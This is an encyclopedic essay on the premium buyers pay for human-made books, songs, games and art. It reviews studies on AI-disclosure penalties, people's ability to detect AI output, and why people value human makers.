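# The premium for human-made work and the incentive to pass off AI output as human

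## Human authorship as something buyers cannot check

The human-made premium is the extra value that buyers place on a book, song or picture when they believe a person made it. Some buyers pay more for such a work, and others only think better of it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and sound on request, has made it hard to check whether a person made a work. Sellers of AI-made work can often still get the premium by not disclosing how it was made. Lawmakers, platforms and trade groups have responded with disclosure rules and "human-made" certificates.

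Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 American readers a short story that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Everyone first read a biography of Brown and was told that the story was representative of his writing. Half the readers were then told that the story came from ChatGPT. The other half were told nothing more and saw a picture of a person at a typewriter. Midway through the story, the researchers asked how much of a fifty-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. Readers who were told about ChatGPT rated the writing 0.28 standard deviations lower, with some of the widest gaps on authenticity and literary merit, but they offered almost exactly as much money as the others. Since both groups read the same words, the gap in ratings came from what they believed about the author, which they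 could not have checked from the text.

### Search, experience and credence attributes

Economists sort the qualities of a good by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase". *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) uses the example of a restaurant meal. A diner can read the price on the menu and learn how the dish tastes by eating it, but even then cannot verify that the ingredients were organic. Sellers exploit this kind of ignorance. Lantzy and colleagues cite research in which as many as half of the car repairs that mechanics recommended were unnecessary.

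A novel has all three kinds of quality. Its price and length are search attributes, whether it holds the reader's interest is an experience attribute, and whether a person wrote it is now a credence attribute. The word "expensive" in Darby and Karni's definition matters because authorship can be checked. A determined buyer could ask for notebooks and early drafts, or sit with the author while she writes, but that is too much trouble for a paperback.

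Until a few years ago, only a person could write a passable novel, so buyers could infer human authorship from the quality of the writing, even if the name on the cover was false. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) measured how far that inference has weakened. They asked 28 writers trained in creative writing and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, and had judges compare the results blind. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained the models further on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred the AI version in both cases. Ordinary readers can therefore no longer infer from high quality that a person wrote the text.

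Customer reviews are not much help either. They work well for experience attributes, since the reviewer has eaten the meal or finished the book, but a reviewer who cannot tell who wrote a book can only pass on a suspicion. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 low-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI. Some of these reviewers had concrete evidence, while others seemed to use "AI-generated" to mean shallow. The book that drew the most suspicion still had a 4.1-star rating, although half of its critical reviews called it AI-generated.

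### How well people recognise AI work unaided

The large body of research on whether people can recognize AI output is mostly discouraging, but results vary by medium. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and drew 34 accuracy estimates from them. Accuracy was clearly above the 50% expected from guessing in only 2 of 24 estimates for text, compared with 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices.

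That tally makes people look somewhat worse at spotting AI output than they are. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many items each one judged, so studies with few raters could hardly ever pass. The successes exclude two raters who spotted AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two expert poets who picked out the AI poem. Still, accuracy in the larger text studies clusters near 50%. Across the essays, manuscripts and application statements in the review, accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%. In one small study from the review that bears directly on shoppers, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people without that warning.

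A study of news text found a similar result, though its evidence is weaker. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between the scores readers gave to human and machine writing. About 98% of the items were machine-made, so the comparison relies on relatively few human-written ones.

How well people can identify AI-made images depends heavily on the kind of picture. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people sorted real photographs of faces from portraits by two 2025 image generators, with an average accuracy of 85.2%. That is good even though two thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-made, so that a person who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67% if the trials matched the pool. Accuracy was lower for art in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), ranging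 from 59.0% among people with no familiarity with art to 66.9% among self-described experts. The same survey suggests that motivated buyers may not be able to protect themselves. Respondents who disliked AI art were no worse at the task overall, but when their favourite picture was AI-made, they recognised it as such only 20% of the time, against 44% for the respondents most favourable to AI art. People seem to take their own liking for a picture as a sign that a person made it.

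In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of songs in which exactly one came from Suno, a service that generates songs from text prompts. In 43% of answers the listener chose "both", "neither" or "cannot say". Among the rest, listeners picked the right song 53% of the time when the pair was random, which is no better than chance, and 66% when the two songs closely resembled each other. Someone listening on a streaming service has no matched human song for comparison. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, run by the polling firm Ipsos for the French streaming company Deezer (2025), each person heard two AI tracks and one human track, and a much-quoted 97% "failed". If failing means at least one mistake in three, a person tossing a coin would fail 87.5% of the time, so the figure doesn't show how often listeners misjudge a single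 song.

Buyers of computer games also could not tell AI work from human work in a market with real money at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, asked buyers who had no information about a game's origin how likely it was that a person had designed it. They gave AI-designed games a 59.3% chance and human-designed games a 58.2% chance, a difference well within noise.

The clearest exceptions are people with practice. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that these users are accurate and robust detectors of AI text. Musical practice and prior knowledge of AI music also helped Figueiredo's listeners. Pooling judgments may help too. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) argues this from a Reddit forum where members examine suspicious media together. Authorship is therefore closer to an experience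 attribute for a minority of buyers, but it is a credence attribute for most, and sellers can profit by passing off AI output to them as human.

### Passing off and its forms

From here on, passing off means leading buyers to believe that AI output is human work, either by a false statement or by silence when buyers will assume a human made it. In English law, the term means a different wrong, in which one trader damages another's goodwill by misleading customers into thinking his goods come from the other trader. Only the imitated trader, not the deceived customer, can sue for this. Selling an AI-written story as the work of a living novelist without her consent could be both wrongs.

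The plainest way to pass off AI output as human is to make an explicit false claim, such as printing "written without AI" on the cover of a book that a model wrote. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) printed "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" above a 200-word story by the AI model Claude, with ethical approval and a debriefing afterwards.

Their experiment also shows why silence belongs in the definition. Asked how long the story had taken to write, readers who saw J. Taylor's name typically guessed 148 minutes, and those who saw Claude's typically guessed 6. Readers who saw no author line typically guessed 75, which suggests that many of them had a person in mind. Abel and Johnson's control group also took the author to be a person, though they were told nothing false about who wrote the story; the biography and the typewriter were enough. In Deezer's survey, 58%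 of streaming users believed that their service had never recommended a fully AI-generated song to them. Silence does not mislead on a Reddit forum where people share their Suno songs, because nobody there assumes that a band made them. As buyers come to expect AI work in ordinary shops, silence there will mislead fewer of them and will gradually stop being passing off.

Inventing an author misleads buyers more than simply not disclosing AI use, because a name, a face and a life story suggest that a human made the work before buyers think to ask. Dibia found reviewers complaining about invented authors, with remarks such as "author doesn't exist", and some of the gardening books had invented authors too.

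A seller can deceive buyers indirectly by lying to a platform or publisher. Some retailers now ask whether a book contains AI-generated text. If an author falsely answers "no", the missing label misleads readers even if the author never addresses them. A false answer is worth more to the seller on a platform that labels AI work reliably, because buyers there have learned to assume that unlabelled work is human.

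People can also pass off human work as a machine's. The showmen behind the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton", hid a human player inside it.

### How much AI makes it AI work

Much current work is made by both a person and a machine, though the discussion so far has assumed that it is one or the other. If an author runs a finished manuscript through an AI spelling checker, calling the book human-made misleads almost nobody, because the sentences are hers and few readers suppose that authors work without such tools. If she asks a model for the outline and then writes every sentence herself, whether the description misleads depends on the reader. Someone who buys her books for the prose gets what he expected, but a reader of detective stories, who pays largely for the plot, may feel cheated.

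Human authorship is even harder to check when the author revises a model's draft, because the human share could be anything from a few changed adjectives to a complete rewrite. Outsiders cannot see how much of the draft survived, and after several passes the author may not know either.

When a ghostwriter writes a politician's memoir, the name on the cover is misleading, but the claim that a person wrote the book is true. This is not passing off in the sense used here, because no AI output is involved. It would be passing off if the ghostwriter secretly had a model write the chapters, and the politician might be among the people deceived.

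With repeated prompting, a person may direct all of the finished work without writing any of it. The "human" games in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were made this way. Participants described changes to an AI coding agent over three rounds, tried the result between rounds, and never had to write code. Amateurs typed about 60 words per game in total, and professionals from creative industries typed 89. Four fifths of the producers were at least moderately proud of their game. The experimenters avoided the labelling problem by telling buyers that the game came from a participant "who worked with an AI", but a shop label has less room for such an explanation.

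In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), participants would give up $0.85 of their pay to have ChatGPT generate content for them. When it only polished their own text, its help was worth $0.17 to them on an argumentative essay and $0.06 on a story. Buyers would probably most want to know about generated content, the kind of help writers valued most.

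*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) proposes a standard called constitutive human presence for works that mix human and AI contributions. A work keeps its human premium if a person's judgment, attention or authorship is part of what the buyer is paying for, and loses it if the human part is incidental. This handles the spelling checker well and explains why the outline case divides readers. But the standard depends on what each buyer wants, and a single label has to serve all buyers.

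Buyers seem to differ in how much AI involvement they will accept. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which even slight AI involvement sharply cut the value of an artwork. For buyers who react this way, the threshold for acceptable AI use is close to zero. Yet 61.9% of Abel and Johnson's readers said a different kind of author would not have changed what they offered, so a label would hardly matter to them. Existing labels also use different thresholds. Deezer tags tracks that are "100% AI-generated", while the Suno forum has a separate tag for songs with human-written lyrics.

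Every label, and every question a platform asks sellers, needs a threshold for how much AI use counts. A novelist who took only her outline from a model can truthfully answer "no" to a retailer that asks whether AI wrote her book and "yes" to one that asks whether she used AI to make it.

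## How large the premium for human-made work is

To measure the premium for human-made work, a researcher shows two groups the same work, tells one group that a person made it and the other that AI made it, and compares how much each group values it. If a gallery sells oil paintings for $800 and AI prints for $40, the $760 difference doesn't measure this premium, because the paintings may also be larger, rarer or better.

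Researchers measure value in four ways that are easy to confuse. Ratings are the scores people give a work. Stated willingness to pay is the sum they say they would pay when nobody will collect it. Incentivised willingness to pay is the sum they offer when the experimenter will actually collect the money. Market behaviour is what customers buy in an actual shop. A 6% fall in ratings does not mean a publisher would lose 6% of its revenue, and it might lose none.

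### Ratings

Most of the evidence concerns ratings of short fiction and poetry. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants usually scored a short piece written by ChatGPT and credited to either AI or a person. The AI credit lowered scores by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school. For a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7, that is about 0.3 points.

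Raj and colleagues spent most of their 16 experiments trying to shrink or increase the penalty, as their *Online Appendix* describes. They compared first-person with third-person narration and poems with prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some participants to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality, and had some read an article about the emotional abilities of AI beforehand. Almost nothing they tried changed the penalty, and the effects they did find did not replicate. Alien characters reduced the penalty in one experiment but seemed, if anything, to increase it slightly in the follow-up. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty once but made no difference in the next two attempts.

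Any one of these experiments could give a misleading result because the effect is small. In the earliest, 1,342 people each read one of six poems. Averaged over the six poems, crediting AI lowered the scores for quality, creativity and enjoyment. A regression that let the effect vary by topic and narration found no clear penalty, because each estimate rested on far fewer readers. The first version of the research, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference for creative or descriptive writing. The later result is more trustworthy because its total sample is larger.

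In nearly all of these experiments the human author was "a participant in a prior study", an anonymous amateur. The 6.2% is therefore a premium for writing by any person, and the premium might be larger for an author readers admire. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, where the supposed human author was a published writer, the gap was 0.28 standard deviations, meaning that about 61% of the readers who credited the writer gave a higher score than the average reader who credited ChatGPT. The two results are in different units, so we can't tell from them whether a known name widens the gap.

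An AI credit lowered the appeal even of stories that people had presumably written without AI, so it probably did more than help readers notice the faults of machine writing in ChatGPT's stories from 2023. Raj and colleagues gave each of 1,572 readers one of five winning stories from a writing competition held between 2018 and 2022, with one of three credits. Compared with crediting the story to a person, crediting it to an AI model lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and crediting it to a person who had used an AI model lowered it by 0.390 points. Three other experiments in the series also found no reliable difference between AI as author and AI as tool.

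*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that readers rated argumentative essays and creative stories lower when they learned of AI help, especially when the AI had generated new content. The ratings often varied more as well, which suggests that some readers minded much more than others. These findings are compatible with Raj and colleagues' result, because the credit in their study did not specify what the AI had done, and readers may have imagined that it did most of the writing. If so, an author who used AI only to polish her sentences would lose less in ratings by saying exactly that than by disclosing only "AI assistance".

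### A bonus for people or a penalty for AI

An experiment that labels work as human-made or AI-made can measure the gap in value between the labels, but not whether the human label raised the value or the AI label lowered it. Telling these apart requires a third group that sees no label, and the result depends on who that group assumes made the work. Suppose the gap is G and buyers who see no label think the work is human-made with probability p. If the value they place on it rises in proportion to p, the human label adds (1 − p) × G and the AI label subtracts p × G.

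Where nearly everyone assumes a human maker, p is close to 1, and almost the whole gap is a penalty for AI. A "human-made" label adds little because buyers already believe the work is human-made. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers of computer games knew that AI had designed some of the games and put p at about 0.59, so any gap between the labels would have been roughly 40% bonus for human work and 60% penalty for AI. As p falls, the total gap stays the same and the bonus makes up more of it.

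In 2023, when generative AI was still new to most people, Horton and colleagues found in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* that people valued art more when it was described as human-made than when it was described as AI-made. The bias persisted when AI had only assisted a human artist. People also gave the human in a collaboration more credit if they had first considered art made by AI alone.

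Zhang and Gosline's *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023) reports that participants thought better of persuasive content when they knew a person had produced it, but no worse of it when they knew it came from AI. MIT Sloan contrasts this finding with the traditional idea of "algorithmic aversion", a general dislike of letting machines do human tasks. The formula predicts this pattern for readers who do not picture a human author to begin with, and some readers of advertising copy may not. A human credit may also bring goodwill of its own, which the formula leaves out.

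Zhang and Gosline contrast their result with a 2022 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people who received a consoling email thought less of the sender if they believed the sender had used AI to write it. All of the emails were written by people. Someone who opens a message of sympathy assumes the sender wrote it, so p is near its maximum and the formula predicts a pure penalty.

### Payment

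A reader who dislikes AI can give a story a lower score without spending any money, so ratings are weak evidence of how much more people will pay for human-made work. Opinion polls have the same weakness. *Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew poll in which half of Americans said they liked a painting less after learning that AI had made it, but they weren't deciding whether to buy it.

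Economists often measure what people would actually pay with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, published in 1964. The buyer states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her maximum, she buys at that price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy. Her answer affects whether she buys but not the price, so she does best to answer honestly. Suppose the ending of a story is worth 20 cents to her. If she says 30, she may have to pay 25 cents for it, and if she says 10, she may miss the chance to buy it for 15.

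Abel and Johnson used this method for the ending of their story, and also let readers offer up to six minutes of work transcribing text. Readers offered about 18 cents on average, and the two groups differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work. Reading time differed by about 2%, which could easily be chance.

The same readers' stated willingness to pay did not match their incentivised offers. After the readers had made their offers, the researchers asked whether they would have offered a different amount for a story by the other kind of author. In reply, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing and 1.5% said more for AI writing. Among those who claimed to value human writing more, crediting the story to ChatGPT lowered ratings by half a standard deviation, nearly twice the average effect. Yet they offered practically the same money and time whichever author they thought had written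 the story.

The experiment is too small to establish that the premium exists only in ratings and not in payment. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the label's effect on ratings carried over to offers at the same rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would lower offers by about 1.3 cents, or 7%. Abel and Johnson could rule out only falls in payment of more than 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 2.5 cents based on their other figures. They could therefore have missed a fall in payment fully in line with the fall in ratings.

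The offers also came halfway through the story, after readers had spent a couple of minutes with the characters. Some will have wanted to know what happened regardless of who wrote it. The label might matter more to a shopper deciding whether to begin a book, who isn't yet curious about the story. Reading time only partly addresses this problem, because participants were paid to take part.

In one of their 16 experiments, Raj and colleagues let 864 participants give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no detectable difference. The test adds little to Abel and Johnson's result. The AI credit on its own had no clear effect on appeal ratings in this experiment either, so there was little reason to expect an effect on payment. A single yes-or-no choice at ten cents also detects a change only in people whose valuation crosses that price.

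#### Games

Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,025 participants in which buyers made offers to play a redesigned computer game for at least a minute instead of the plain black-and-white original. The experiment used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, with random prices between $0 and $1. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 37 cents for games that amateurs had designed with an AI coding agent and 47 cents for games that an AI had designed alone. Buyers in a later study also rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished.

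The AI's games were better liked, so a simple price comparison would not isolate the label's effect. The researchers therefore measured the AI's price lead twice, once among buyers who did not know a game's origin and once among buyers who did. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents without disclosure and 6.0 cents with it. The 0.8-cent difference is the human-made premium in this market. It is about 2% of the price of a human-designed game and could easily be due to chance.

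Buyers correctly recalled 92.8% of the labels afterwards, so they had noticed them. As an appeal to generosity, some buyers were told that their payment would go to the person who designed the game, and others that it would not affect that person's earnings. The AI's lead was statistically the same in both groups.

This result is also imprecise. The published test statistics imply an error of about six cents in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a premium of 10% or even 15%. The labels are a bigger problem. The "human" designers had also worked through an AI, so buyers were choosing between a person directing an AI and an AI working alone. Readers in the study by Raj and colleagues penalized those two credits equally. If game buyers feel the same way, the gap between the labels would be near zero even for buyers who would pay a large premium for a game made without any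 AI. The experiment found no detectable premium for human direction of an AI, but it did not test whether a game with hand-written code would earn one.

Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their finding extends to "superstar markets, such as music or books". The buyers in their study knew nothing about the producer except that a person was involved, whereas people often buy a record because of who is singing.

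#### Songs

The music evidence does show a fall in payment. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement ran three studies of how people react to AI-generated songs. In surveys from 2018 and 2021, before most people had used generative AI, most respondents were not averse to it in music. In a 2024 experiment with electronic dance music, both with and without vocals, telling listeners that AI had made a song or playlist did not lower their ratings.

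Their last experiment, also from 2024, added pop. It varied whether a song came from a person or from AI, and whether listeners were told which. The abstract of the resulting paper, *When Music is Made by AI*, appears in New Economics Papers (2026), a digest of working papers. Listeners generally could not tell the two kinds of song apart. Without labels, they slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay the same for both kinds. Once they knew that AI had composed a song, they liked it less and were willing to pay less for it. The label therefore probably caused the difference in willingness to pay.

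Pop listeners account for most of that fall. With the earlier null result for electronic dance music, this suggests that the premium can differ between two genres on the same streaming service. Friedrichsen and colleagues' summary of the research reports the fall but not its size, so it doesn't provide a percentage for pop to compare with the 6.2% for stories.

#### Art prints

*Valuing AI Art* (Lane, Pickard and Walker, 2024) used laboratory auctions to compare real bids for human and AI pictures, after an online survey to select images whose origin people could not guess. Their 2025 paper gives the result in its title, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. This is hard to reconcile with the auctions by Mandel and Imas mentioned earlier, in which even slight AI involvement sharply cut the value of an artwork.

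Lane and colleagues, joined by Timo Heinrich, have since extended the auctions to a general British sample and a second good, mugs printed with haiku. Their TUHH working paper, *A Silver Lining?*, appeared in July 2026. The registered design, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), uses a second-price auction. Four bidders with £12 each submit sealed bids for ten items in turn. The computer picks one round to count, and the highest bidder in that round gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, a winner's own bid doesn't set the price, so bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Despite the earlier null result, the researchers predicted lower bids for AI items.

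All the labels in this design are true, so it doesn't deceive bidders, but the human and AI prints are then different pictures. The researchers planned to match the prints in advance on how much people said they would pay, and to adjust for how appealing other people found them. Any remaining difference in quality would look like an effect of the label. Raj and colleagues could use identical texts, but only by misinforming some readers about who or what wrote them.

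The planned sample also indicates how small a premium the auctions could detect. Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a planned sample of 1,068 participants, with a target of 252 usable ones for each label and good. The team chose this target to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a little under 60 pence based on the spread of bids in the laboratory. A publisher or print shop with thin margins would care about a much smaller gap, but detecting one half as large would take about four times as many bidders.

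### Market behaviour

The best market study is Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), which covers 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords on one of the largest stock-image platforms. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and it put the policy into effect six months later. It kept AI images out of its "editorial" category, which includes pictures of real brands, so keywords such as Starbucks or Chanel served as a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam used difference-in-differences to measure how much more the keywords open to AI images changed than those closed to them.

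After the change, the number of new images per month rose by 78% in the open markets relative to the closed ones. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of images made without AI fell by about a third. The number of artists working without AI fell by 23%. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes consumers as choosing AI images over human ones. That wording is a little strong, since buyers were still licensing plenty of both.

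These figures do not measure the premium. Every AI image was supposed to carry a label, so there were no unlabelled AI images to compare, as Goldberg and Lam acknowledge. All images also cost the same under the platform's subscriptions, so a premium could show up only in which images sold, and there is little sign of it there. The chance that a new image would sell fell by 4.8 percentage points overall, from an average of about a third, and by 5.6 points for images made without AI. Labelled AI images therefore seem to have sold about as readily as the others. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman at a petrol pump probably cares mainly whether it fits the article, and buyers who also cared about AI use could filter by it.

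Human artists fared better in pictures of people than in other categories. Goldberg and Lam link this to the platform's legal rules rather than to a preference for real faces. Sellers must supply a signed release for any human likeness, which is harder to get for an AI-generated face.

CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used by architects and game designers, found nearly the opposite. Rogelberg reports that AI models made up one in six uploads between June 2025 and May 2026 but only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue. The average sale of an AI model therefore brought in about 43% as much as the average sale overall. About 20% of customers had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one and found that it worked well.

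The gap is probably smaller than it looks. CGTrader began accepting AI-generated models only about a year before the report, and most of the more than two million models in its catalogue must be older. AI's share of everything on sale was therefore well below one in six, and that lower share is the one to compare with its 2.6% of sales. Dalia Lasaite, the company's chief executive, attributes the gap to the higher quality of human work, not to dislike of AI. Customers can reject a badly built 3D model without caring who made it, because it causes trouble as soon as a designer tries to use it.

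Smartphone apps are another example of how AI work can sell badly for reasons other than its label. Dennis Zhang, a marketing professor at Washington University in St. Louis, estimated that coding agents had raised the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026. The number of apps with more than ten reviews fell over the same period. Zhang told Rogelberg that the results are not causal. One explanation he offers is that AI has let inexperienced people publish apps, and those apps are worse. Such apps could do badly even if no customer knew how they were made.

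### Goods that show a premium

The table gives the effect of learning that AI made or helped make a work. The last two rows instead report sales on real marketplaces and do not compare labels.

| Study | Good | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* | Stories and poems | Ratings | 6.2% lower |
| *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* | Essays and stories | Ratings | Lower, especially if AI generated content |
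| Horton and colleagues | Art | Perceived value | Lower than for human-labelled art |
| Zhang and Gosline | Persuasive content | Evaluations | Bonus for human work, no penalty for AI |
| Abel and Johnson | Short story | Ratings | 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Abel and Johnson | Short story | Incentivised payment | 0.2 cents' difference on about 18, not significant |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues | Pop and electronic dance songs | Liking and willingness to pay | Lower, mainly among pop listeners |
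| Conlon and Schwardmann | Computer games | Incentivised payment | AI's lead 6.8 cents blind, 6.0 disclosed; change not significant |
| Lane and colleagues | Art prints | Auction bids | No difference in the laboratory |
| Goldberg and Lam | Stock images | Sales | Total up 39% once labelled AI images arrived |
| Rogelberg | 3D models | Sales | AI one in six uploads, 2.6% of sales |

Stories, poems and pop songs show a premium in how people rate them, as does art in the one study here that asked about perceived value. Only pop songs also show a premium in what people are willing to pay. The payment evidence for art conflicts, and there is no sign that a human label adds monetary value to computer games or stock images. The 3D models sold badly, but probably because of their quality.

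For stories, the real-money evidence is consistent with a premium of anywhere from zero to about 14%, the largest drop in payment compatible with Abel and Johnson's data. Apart from the art auctions, the real-money experiments involved a dollar or less, and none sold anything like a $30 hardback or a commissioned portrait.

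## Why people pay for a human maker, and whether that will last

Whether the premium lasts depends on what causes it. If readers rate AI stories lower because they expect them to be bad, they should stop once AI stories are reliably good. If they want a connection to a particular person, or something few others own, better AI won't change their minds, and an abundance of cheap AI work could make human work more attractive.

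### Effort as a sign of quality

Most people can't easily judge how good a painting is, so they go partly by how hard it seems to have been to make, a shortcut psychologists call the effort heuristic. The heuristic puts AI work at a disadvantage before anyone looks closely, because people assume the work took almost no time, as Todasco and Cesare's readers did with the story credited to Claude.

A premium that rests on this shortcut should shrink as buyers discover that quick work can be good. Some demand for human work seems to be of this kind. Dalia Lasaite of CGTrader told Rogelberg that buyers prefer human-made 3D models "at least at this point", and she attributes the poor sales of AI-generated ones to their quality.

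Art may be different. According to Columbia Business School's summary of *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, participants thought AI-labelled pictures showed as much skill as human-labelled ones, but less creativity and labour. In one exercise, they valued the AI-labelled pictures 62% lower. If effort mattered only as a sign of skill, they should have valued both equally.

People may value effort for its own sake, as the literary scholars Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni argue in Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*. They point out that Milton and Joyce both believed writing had ruined their eyesight, and they think readers resent AI because it sacrifices nothing to produce its work. On this view, the premium would outlast any improvement in AI. But audiences don't seem to penalize human artists when the work comes easily. Paul McCartney has said the tune of "Yesterday" came to him in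 a dream, and few listeners think less of it for that.

The survey that bears most directly on effort is weak. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) questioned 70 people, 71% of them students, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work. They answered a single yes-or-no question with no price attached and no money at stake, so the survey can't show how much anyone would pay. It also can't show that effort caused the preference, because everyone had just seen sample works with signs of effort and no comparison group saw the works without them. Abel and Johnson found that readers who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so when the money was real.

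Sultana and colleagues' respondents chose process videos more often than any other sign of effort, including time spent and written explanations. Artists who take commissions online have relied on such evidence, but members of digital-art communities in *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) believed that process videos and layer files had gradually lost credibility as they became easier to fabricate. The premium can therefore fall even if buyers still value visible effort, because they no longer trust the evidence of it.

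Perceived authenticity probably explains the gap in ratings for fiction better than perceived effort does. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports this result from Raj and colleagues' 16 experiments.

### A felt link to the maker

Many people treat an object as though it carried something of its maker. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, trace this to two beliefs, essentialism (that people and things have a hidden inner nature) and contagion (that this nature can pass by contact). Together, these would explain why collectors pay more for prints with low serial numbers, which are closer to the moment of creation, even though the prints look alike.

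The best-known evidence is *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015), a set of four studies in which people found products more attractive when described as handmade. Participants seemed to feel that such products "contain love", which accounted for much of the effect even after the researchers controlled for perceived effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride. According to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press release from the American Marketing Association, many participants said they would pay up to 17% more in an imagined purchase.

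The effect also depends on the occasion. People were keener to buy handmade goods as gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant acquaintances. They paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the product that worked best. QUT (2025) describes a study in which the handmade label raised willingness to pay only among shoppers who were not in a hurry.

Better AI should not remove the effect, since it doesn't depend on machine goods being worse. Machine-made mugs and soap were already good in 2015. But a preference can last while the trade that serves it shrinks. McGurk and Khachaturov note that factories drove down the earnings of hand workers in many trades and eventually displaced much of the handicraft sector.

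It is less obvious that the effect carries over from mugs to novels, because a potter touches every mug she sells but an author never handles the file that an e-book reader receives. Still, writers and artists report something like it about their own work. In three experiments with 651 people, Carson and colleagues found that makers felt less authentic about creative work they had done with AI and thought it contained less of their love. The difference in love statistically accounted for the difference in authenticity, over and above effort, uniqueness, quality and expense. These are self-reports that move together, so they don't prove that makers felt less authentic because they thought the work contained less of their love.

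Contagion also predicts that a little AI can spoil a whole work, which fits the result of Mandel and Imas's art auctions. That result would be hard to explain if bidders were paying only for the share of the work a person had done.

### Communication between minds

A reader may value a poem because she takes it as a message from someone who has felt something. If so, readers should value human work more than AI work, however well the AI writes, as long as they believe that nobody is speaking to them through the AI's work.

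*Beauty Is Human* shows how closely people connect being moved with a human maker. In an online test, people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and were asked to name a favourite. Among people who named a given picture as their favourite, 76.6% thought a person had made it, compared with 54.6% of everyone else who judged the same pictures. The gap was in the same direction for all 50 pictures, and about as large for the AI-made ones as for the human-made ones. In a separate experiment, 230 people rated poems on a seven-point scale before guessing who had written them. Each extra point raised the chance that they guessed "human" by 11.5 percentage points.

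Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, who analysed both datasets, suggest that people reason from their own response. If a picture moves them, they conclude there must be a mind behind it. The data also fit the reverse order, in which people enjoy a work more because they already believe a person made it. Or a sense of intention in the picture could lead people both to enjoy it and to believe a person made it. An experiment that changed people's mood without changing the picture could help separate these accounts, but nobody has yet run it on these pictures.

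If people do infer a mind from their own enjoyment, then as AI poems become more moving, more readers of unlabelled ones will believe a person wrote them and enjoy them as messages from that person. Only a label would let these readers know that no person did. Readers who are told the truth would then still pay a premium for human work, while the rest would pay it for AI work.

Raj and colleagues' experiments are some evidence against this explanation. If readers want to hear about human experience from someone who has had it, they should mind AI authorship less in a story about aliens or robots than in one about people. But changing the characters did not reliably shrink the penalty. However, readers may also hear a human voice in a story about robots.

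The explanation also depends on what people believe about AI. A reader who came to think that a language model had experiences might read its poems as expressing those experiences, and the premium would disappear for that reader.

### Support for human livelihoods

Some buyers may pay more for human work to keep artists employed, much as others buy fair-trade coffee. This premium would grow as more illustrators and musicians lost work. It would depend on buyers trusting that the money reaches the maker, so a platform that kept most of it would weaken the motive.

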